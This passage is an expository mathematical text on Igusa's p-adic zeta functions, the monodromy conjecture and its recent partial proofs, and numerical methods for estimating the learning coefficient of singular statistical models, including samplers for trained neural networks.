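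With three squares, the exponent itself differs from the real one. For every odd prime p, x² + y² + z² = 0 has p² solutions modulo p, and all but the origin are smooth points of the surface. The zeta function is

Zₚ(s) = (1 − p⁻¹)(1 − p⁻³T) / ((1 − p⁻¹T)(1 − p⁻³T²)),

and its poles have real parts −1 and −3/2. The smooth points produce the pole at −1. Over the real numbers there are none, because the three squares vanish together only at the origin.

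| f | Largest pole of the real integral of \|f\|^s (order) | Largest real part of a pole of Zₚ, for odd p (order) |
|---|---|---|
| x² | −1/2 (1) | −1/2 (1) |
| y² − x³ | −5/6 (1) | −5/6 (1) |
| x² + y² | −1 (1) | −1 (1 or 2, depending on p) |
| x² + y² + z² | −3/2 (1) | −1 (1) |

A regular model with three parameters has λ = 3/2, so we could not read λ off Igusa's zeta function of its K.

The marginal likelihood also has a p-adic analogue, the average of exp(2πi f(x)/p^k) over all x modulo p^k. The oscillating factor replaces exp(−nK), and p^k replaces n. For f = x² and odd p, this average is a Gauss sum divided by p^k, and its absolute value is p^(−k/2), just as the marginal likelihood for K = x² decays like n^(−1/2). For a sum of three squares, the average is the cube of the average for x², so its absolute value is p^(−3k/2), which matches the regular exponent 3/2. The pole of Zₚ at −1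 does not affect this exponent, because the contributions of the smooth points cancel when the integrand oscillates.

Nguyen and Yasuda prove a bound of this kind for polynomials that have an isolated singularity and whose variables have weights w₁, …, w_d such that every term has the same total weight D. Under a further condition on D, the average is at most a constant times p^(−k(w₁ + … + w_d)/D), and the same constant works for all large primes. Igusa hoped such bounds would help show when an equation has integer solutions.

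### Removing the prime

Denef found a formula for Zₚ that separates the geometry of a resolution from the prime. For all but finitely many p,

Zₚ(s) = p^(−d) Σ c_I(p) ∏ (p − 1)/(p^(N_i s + h_i + 1) − 1).

The sum runs over sets I of divisors, the product runs over the divisors in I, and c_I(p) is the number of points modulo p that lie on exactly those divisors.

Now treat p as a real number and let it go to 1. Each factor in the product tends to 1/(N_i s + h_i + 1). By an argument that Veys calls heuristic, the number c_I(p) tends to the Euler characteristic of the corresponding set of complex points, an integer that generalizes the count of vertices minus edges plus faces of a polyhedron. The result is the topological zeta function, which Denef and François Loeser introduced. They also proved that it does not depend on the resolution. For the cusp, the limit of the formula above is

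(5 + 4s)/((1 + s)(5 + 6s)),

and its poles are −1 and −5/6, without the periodic copies.

The coefficients of the motivic zeta function record the sets 𝒳ₙ of curves along which f vanishes to order n, and they keep more information than the numbers of points in Zₚ. The motivic zeta function determines the topological zeta function, and Zₚ for all but finitely many p. Some of its poles can be missing from the functions it determines. Veys gives x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³ + x₄³ + x₅⁶ as an example where the topological zeta function is missing one.

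### The monodromy conjecture

For the real integral, every pole is obtained by subtracting a whole number from a root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial b. The proof uses integration by parts, which has no p-adic counterpart because there is no useful derivative for complex-valued functions of a p-adic variable. Igusa computed several complicated p-adic examples, found that the real part of every pole was a root of b, and conjectured that this is always true.

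The conjecture is named after monodromy, which describes how the complex level set f = t near a point where f = 0 changes as a small nonzero t goes once around 0. The level set returns to itself, but its parts may have changed places. This gives a linear map on the level set's cohomology, which describes its components, loops and higher-dimensional holes. The eigenvalues of this map are all roots of unity. For f = x², the level set is the two points ±√t. One turn swaps them, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The poles have real part −1/2, and exp(2πi · (−1/2)) = −1 is one of these eigenvalues.

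The monodromy conjecture is that, for a polynomial f with rational coefficients and all but finitely many primes p, every pole s₀ of Zₚ gives a monodromy eigenvalue exp(2πi Re s₀) at some complex point where f = 0. The strong form is that Re s₀ is a root of b. It implies the first form, because Kashiwara and Malgrange proved that exp(2πi r) is an eigenvalue for every root r of b. There are corresponding conjectures for the topological and motivic zeta functions, and the motivic version implies the others. *On 'maximal' poles of zeta functions, roots of b-functions* (Melle-Hernández, Torrelli and Veys, 2009) also discusses a still stronger version, in which the order of a pole is at most its multiplicity as a root of b.

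Veys works out the curve (y² − x³)² = x⁶y. Six blow-ups resolve it, and the candidate real parts are

−1, −1/2, −5/12, −3/7, −7/15 and −13/30.

Only −1, −5/12 and −13/30 are poles, and all three are roots of b. The eigenvalues are 1 and the primitive roots of unity of orders 6, 10, 12 and 30. Poles at −1/2, −3/7 and −7/15 would require eigenvalues of orders 2, 7 and 15 respectively, so any of them would have been a counterexample to the conjecture if it had not cancelled. The converse of the conjecture is false, since b has 19 roots and most of them are not poles.

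Nobody has found a general reason for these cancellations. Veys writes that all proofs of known cases are ad hoc. They usually consist of working out enough about the poles and the eigenvalues separately and then comparing the two lists.

### What mathematicians have proved so far

Loeser proved the strong conjecture for two variables in 1988, and this is still the only dimension in which it is known for every polynomial. In more variables, there are results for special families. For example, *The local motivic monodromy conjecture for simplicial nondegenerate singularities* (Larson, Payne and Stapledon, 2022) proves the eigenvalue form for a class of functions whose monomial exponents determine a resolution. *Remarks on the monodromy conjecture for symmetric determinantal hypersurfaces* (2026) proves the strong form for the determinant of a symmetric matrix of variables.

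Several more cases followed in 2026, some of them with the help of AI. In May, Wu proved the strong conjecture for the topological zeta function of any product of linear factors (*The strong monodromy conjecture for hyperplane arrangements*, 2026). Suppose an arrangement has degree d in n variables, the origin is the only point on all its hyperplanes, and no change of coordinates splits it into two factors in separate variables. Blowing up the origin gives the ratio n/d. Nero Budur, Mircea Mustață and Zach Teitler had reduced the conjecture for products of linear factors to showing that −n/d is a root of b for every such arrangement. For xy(x + y), this root is −2/3. Wu proved that −k/d is a root for every k from n to d. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think proposed the strategy for proving one of the lemmas. Davis and Yang had already announced a proof that uses Hodge theory.

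In October, Nguyen and Yasuda proved the strong p-adic conjecture for the weighted polynomials described above, for all large primes. The real parts of the poles can only be −1 and −(w₁ + … + w_d)/D. For the cusp, x has weight 2, y has weight 3 and D = 6, so the second value is −5/6. For three squares it is −3/2, which agrees with the formula for Zₚ.

Also in October, *The monodromy conjecture for high-order poles, and norms of residue antiderivatives* (Esterov, 2026) proved the strong motivic conjecture for all poles of order n − 1 in n variables. Earlier work had settled order n, the highest possible, so in three variables only the poles of order 1 remain. A pole of order n − 1 comes from curves on the resolved space along which n − 1 divisors with the same ratio q intersect. Esterov builds a cycle in the level set near such a curve and shows that a certain integral over it is not zero,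 so the cycle is a nonzero eigenvector of the monodromy.

The proof also needs the inequality h ≤ qN at the points where another divisor, with orders N and h, meets the curve. Esterov had assumed that generalizing the known inequality for plane curves in this way was out of reach. He gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra 6.0 his partial results and a different topological argument he meant to use, but the model found and proved the inequality instead. Its first proof was 95 pages and covered isolated singularities in three variables. Esterov then generalized and shortened it, with further help from the model.

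The November result concerns the motivic poles that Budur and colleagues found in February. These poles are the negatives of what they call remarkable numbers, the limits of the codimension of 𝒳ₙ divided by n. For the curve (y² − x³)² = x⁶y, this quotient tends to 5/12 along even n and to 13/30 along odd n, and the two poles other than −1 are −5/12 and −13/30. In February they could not yet show that the negative of every remarkable number is also a root of b.

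Budur, Shi and Zuo (2026), in *The monodromy conjecture for remarkable poles*, proved that the negative of every remarkable number is a root of b. They show that every remarkable number is the ratio of a divisor on a particular partial resolution, the log canonical modification. For each divisor on this space, they then choose a weight for which the complex integral of |f|^(2s) has a pole at minus the divisor's ratio. Kollár's argument for the complex threshold shows that this pole is a root of b. Budur, Shi and Zuo had tried many times to prove the result, with and without AI, and describe AI as essential to the proof they found.

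The general conjecture is still open. Nguyen and Yasuda called it "still widely open" in October, and Budur, Shi and Zuo treated it as a prediction in November.

### Why learning curves do not depend on the conjecture

The proof that ζ has its largest pole at −λ, with order m, uses only resolution of singularities and positivity, not p-adic integrals or monodromy eigenvalues. A counterexample to the conjecture would therefore not change λ, m, or the leading terms of the free energy and the generalization error for any model.

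The smaller poles of ζ do not depend on the conjecture either, because the corresponding statement about real integrals has been proved for a polynomial K and a smooth prior that vanishes near the boundary.

Even for the motivic zeta function, the largest pole is known to be minus the complex threshold. This is also the largest root of b, so any counterexample to the strong motivic conjecture would have to be a pole further to the left.

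A proof of the conjecture would not make λ easier to compute. For most models, K is not a polynomial with rational coefficients, so Igusa's integral is not defined until we replace K by a comparable polynomial, and its poles can depend on which polynomial we choose. For example, the comparable functions (x² + y² + z²)² and x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ both have λ = 3/4. But for odd p, the largest real part of a pole of Zₚ is −1/2 for the first and −3/4 for the second.

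## Can the largest pole be estimated numerically?

λ is known exactly for only a few families of models, including reduced-rank regression, some mixtures and networks with linear units. For most other models, the only known exact method is to resolve the singularities of K, which *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes as intractable in general. For a large network we therefore have to estimate λ from a pole of ζ, from the growth rate of the free energy, or from how the loss varies under the posterior.

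### Extrapolating from positive z

For positive z, we can estimate ζ(z) by drawing parameters from the prior and averaging K^z over them. With finitely many draws, this average is a finite sum of exponentials in z, so it is holomorphic on the whole plane and has no poles. To estimate the poles, we can fit a Padé approximation, which is a ratio of two polynomials that matches a function's known values or derivatives, and find where it becomes infinite. Iriguchi and Watanabe (2007), in *Estimation of Poles of Zeta Function in Learning Theory Using Padé Approximation*, proposed this method as a numerical alternative to blow-ups and reported that it was effective in experiments.

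A few exact values of ζ can be enough to find the largest pole. For K = w² on [0, 1], ζ(1) = 1/3 and ζ(2) = 1/5. The only function of the form A/(z + b) with these values has A = b = 1/2, so its pole is at −1/2, which is correct. For K = x²y² on the unit square, the values at z = 1, 2 and 3 are 1/9, 1/25 and 1/49. Fitting a constant divided by a quadratic polynomial to these values gives exactly 1/(2z + 1)².

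However, small errors can change the estimated poles substantially. If ζ(2) is 1% too low, the same fit has poles at −0.05 and −1.29, which would give λ = 0.05 instead of 0.5. If it is 1% too high, the poles are complex, at −0.35 ± 0.53i. Even with 67,000 draws from the prior, the standard error of ζ(2) is about 1%.

The extrapolation is sensitive because positive powers of K give most weight to parameter values where K is large, while the poles depend on values where K is close to 0. When the model has many parameters, draws from the prior almost never land close enough to 0 in K. The method also requires knowing the true distribution, because K depends on it.

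### Fitting a slope to the free energy

Since −log Z(n) grows like λ log n, we could compute it at two values of n and estimate λ from the slope against log n. For x²y² on the unit square, the earlier formula for Z(n) gives −log Z(1,000) = 2.085 and −log Z(10,000) = 3.006. Dividing the difference by log 10 gives 0.40, 20% below the true λ of 0.5.

There is no sampling noise in this calculation. The error comes entirely from the logarithm in Z(n). At a given n the slope is

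1/2 − 1/(log n + 1.96),

and it does not come within 1% of λ until n is about 10⁸⁶. If we know that m = 2, we can add log log n to −log Z(n) before taking the slope. The result is then 0.525, which is too high, because the constant 1.96 is not negligible beside log n.

### Changing the temperature

With real data, the marginal likelihood is hard to compute. It is easier to keep n fixed and vary the inverse temperature β, the power to which we raise the likelihood. Without noise, this has the same effect as replacing n with nβ. If m = 1, the posterior mean of nβK is therefore about λ, as it was for nK at β = 1. Its variance is also about λ, so nK has mean about λ/β and variance about λ/β².

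We can estimate both from posterior draws. The usual way to get them is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. Let Lₙ(w) be the average log loss on the data, as before, and let E_β denote an average over the posterior at inverse temperature β. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe proved that if β is a constant divided by log n, then

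E_β[nLₙ(w)] = nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β + an error of order √(log n).

When β = 1/log n, the first two terms on the right are the leading terms of the free energy. The average on the left is then WBIC, the criterion in the paper's title, which approximates the free energy using a single run of the sampler.

The low value of β reduces the effect of sampling noise. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and true mean 0, ignoring the edges of the prior,

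β(E_β[nLₙ(w)] − nLₙ(0)) = 1/2 − βg²/2,

where g again has a standard normal distribution. At β = 1 the average over data sets is 0, which tells us nothing about λ. At β = 1/log n with n = 10,000 it is 0.446, much closer to the true value of 1/2.

In practice we do not know w₀. Running the sampler at two temperatures removes the term that contains it:

λ̂ = (E_β₁[nLₙ] − E_β₂[nLₙ]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

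In the normal example, g cancels and the result is exactly 1/2. In general, the error of this estimator is of order 1/√(log n), a factor that falls only from 0.38 at n = 1,000 to 0.27 at a million. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, warn that the error is significant for small samples.

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, let the two temperatures approach each other. The slope becomes a derivative, which equals a variance:

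λ̂ = β² Var_β[nLₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n.

The variance estimator needs only one run and no choice of a second temperature. Imai tested both estimators by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 to data from a single standard normal distribution, a case where λ = 3/4. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the variance estimator averaged 0.835 at n = 50 and 0.764 at n = 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both cases. At n = 1,000, the slope estimator did almost as well with β = 1/log n and 2/log n, averaging 0.777. When the second temperature was only 1.1/log n, the slope estimator's standard deviation rose to 0.89, more than λ.

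Averaging the variance estimator over 100 data sets reduced the standard deviation to 0.013. This averaging is possible only if we can simulate from the true distribution. We can in Imai's application, because the model-selection criterion needs a value of λ for each candidate true distribution.

### Using the loss of the Bayesian prediction

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, deal with the unknown term nLₙ(w₀) differently. They replace it with nTₙ, where Tₙ is the average log loss of the ordinary Bayesian prediction on the data used to form it. The two differ only by a bounded random amount, so

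λ̂ = (WBIC − nTₙ) / log n

also converges to λ. It requires one run at β = 1/log n and one at β = 1.

Their main test uses a mixture of two Poisson distributions when the truth is a single Poisson distribution with mean 3. Again λ is 3/4. With n = 750, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Slope between β = 1/log n and 1.5/log n | 0.777 | 0.230 |
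| Slope between β = 1/log n and 5/log n | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Slope between β = 1/log n and 1,000/log n | 0.808 | 0.085 |
| Imai's variance | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Takio and Suzuki's estimator | 0.758 | 0.066 |

The standard deviations differ mostly because of the denominators. Takio and Suzuki found that the numerators of their estimator and of the slopes have similar variances, but their estimator has a denominator of log n, while the slope in the first row has a denominator only a third as large.

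Their estimator is also less sensitive than Imai's to a faulty sampler. In a test with a mixture of four normal distributions and λ = 1.25, one MCMC run included a stretch of abnormal parameter values. Imai's estimate was 4.07 and theirs was 1.59. Imai's estimator uses a variance, which an outlier affects in proportion to the square of its size, while theirs uses an average, where the effect is proportional only to the outlier's size.

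Both two-component mixtures have m = 1, so these tests say nothing about the error that a logarithm causes. When m is larger, the noise-free value of β E_β[nK] is approximately

λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

For x²y² with β = 1/log n, this average is 0.388 at n = 10,000 and 0.424 at n = 1,000,000. The variance formula gives 0.376 and 0.418.

Reduced-rank regression includes cases with m = 2. Imai estimated λ for 6 × 6 matrices with ranks from 1 to 5, averaging over 100 simulated data sets in each case. All 15 estimates were within 2.5% of the exact values, but every estimate was too low in the ten cases where the model allowed a higher rank than the truth. The formula of Aoyagi and Watanabe gives m = 2 in six of these cases, where the average shortfall was 0.23. The average was 0.16 in the other four, so the logarithm can explain only part of the shortfall.

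### Sampling around a trained network

For a large network, a sampler cannot explore the whole posterior. *The Local Learning Coefficient* therefore introduced an estimator for the neighborhood of a single trained parameter w*:

λ̂(w*) = nβ(E_β[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The average is now over a posterior with the extra factor exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2), which keeps the sampler near w*. The estimator needs the network, its training data and a way to compute gradients, but not the true distribution.

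The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from w*, it repeatedly changes w by

−(ε/2)(nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + √ε · noise,

where ε is the step size, the noise is standard normal, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data. Using batches makes each step cheap, but SGLD no longer has the usual guarantee of sampling from the right distribution.

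Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data and corrects its numerical errors. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers gave nearly identical estimates of λ for n between 100 and 100,000. Furman and Lau also multiplied one layer's weights by a constant and divided the next layer's by the same constant, which changes neither the output of a ReLU network nor λ. The estimates stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but only with each layer's step size adjusted to the scale of its weights.

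The factor with γ only roughly defines a neighborhood. For K = x²y², the local pair at (1, 0) is (1/2, 1). With γ = 1, the factor is a normal density with standard deviation 1, so the sampler can reach the crossing at the origin, where m = 2. If the sampler reaches parameters with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative. A γ that is too large restricts the sampler in directions where the loss rises slowly, which makes the estimate too low.

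### Step size and running time

A calculation for a single direction shows how the step size affects the estimate. Suppose the loss near w* rises like hu²/2 in a coordinate u, which should contribute 1/2 to λ. If we ignore γ and the noise from the batches, each step multiplies u by 1 − a, where a = εnβh/2, and adds noise of variance ε. After t steps the expected contribution is

½ · (1 − (1 − a)^(2t)) / (1 − a/2).

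A single step size has to suit every direction in which the loss curves. For their largest networks, with about 100 million parameters, Furman and Lau used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and n = 10⁶, which makes a about 0.0007h. They ran 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth. With these settings, a direction with h = 0.01 contributes only about 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5, because the sampler has not had time to spread out. At h = 1,400 the contribution is about 1, which is twice the correct value. Above about h = 2,800, the steps overshoot by more each time and the sampler diverges.

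Their practical advice agrees with this calculation. They recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. To detect steps that are too large, they compute the probability that an error-correcting sampler would have accepted each step, and recommend an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

Singularities also cause a problem for the standard proofs of convergence. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that these proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the optimum. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so the gradient grows too fast whenever N is greater than 1. They know of no theorem that explains why local sampling still works.

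### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks, which compute a product of matrices, are the largest models with exact values of λ to compare numerical estimates against. Aoyagi published a formula for their λ in 2024. For ten layers of width 1,000 and a true matrix of zero, the formula gives λ = 275,000, while half the number of parameters is 5,000,000.

Furman and Lau tested SGLD on 545 randomly generated networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range. They made each estimate at a randomly chosen optimal parameter but compared it with the global λ, which is a lower bound for the local value there. Part of any disagreement could therefore have been a true difference between the local and global values rather than an estimation error.

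Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by generating parameters whose local λ they could calculate exactly. Some were the most degenerate optimal points, where λ takes its global value. In smaller networks, of up to about 10,000 parameters, they also used generic optimal points and found λ there by solving a series of integer optimization problems.

They compared five samplers. At the most degenerate points, each had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants, one using a rule called RMSProp and the other resembling the common training method Adam, adapt each parameter's step size to its recent gradients. These two were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less. They were also better at ranking networks by λ, which is often enough for studying training. Their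 advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million.

No sampler was best in every case. In the smaller networks, SGLD was accurate at generic points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers were systematically too high at generic points, which the authors cannot explain. They still recommend RMSProp, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum d/2 by orders of magnitude, while SGLD can return a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

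Deep linear networks are also unusually simple singular models, because their local λ is always half the codimension of the optimal set near the point. This makes the upper bound from a tube around W₀ exact. Good results on these networks do not show that a sampler would find the lower λ at a cusp, where the bound is not exact. They also do not test the effect of m very well. At n = 10⁶, each unit of m beyond the first lowers the estimate by about 0.09, which is a large error if λ is 1/2 but hard to notice if λ is 275,000.

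For nonlinear networks, there is usually no exact value of λ to compare estimates with. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated λ for individual parts of a small language model during training. The RMSProp estimates were consistent and the SGLD estimates were not, but consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. Muta and Imaizumi proved that λ is at least half the rank of the matrix of second derivatives, which provides a partial check because any estimate below that bound is too low. In their experiments on small networks with a smooth activation function, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper bound for the number of large eigenvalues. The exact rank was hard to determine because the eigenvalues decreased gradually toward zero. With ReLU units, for which the theorem does not hold, the pattern was unclear.

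### Estimating the multiplicity

The order m is much harder to estimate than λ. Between n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, log n increases by 6.9 but log log n by only 0.69, so raising m by 1 changes the growth of the free energy over this range by the same amount as lowering λ by 0.1. The random term in the free energy can easily hide a difference of this size.

If we already know λ, we can try to find m from how far an estimate of λ falls below the true value. For x²y² at n = 10,000, the noise-free average is 0.388, which is 0.112 below λ. Multiplying this shortfall by log(nβ) = 6.99 gives 0.78 as an estimate of m − 1, whose true value is 1. But the shortfall is of order 1/log n, while sampling noise in the temperature-based estimators is of order 1/√(log n). A larger data set therefore makes the shortfall smaller relative to the noise, and the only remedy is to average over many independent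 data sets.

Extrapolating ζ has the same difficulty, because a small error splits a pole of order 2 into two poles, as in the example with x²y². Imai leaves estimating m to future work, and the sampling estimators for neural networks return only λ.
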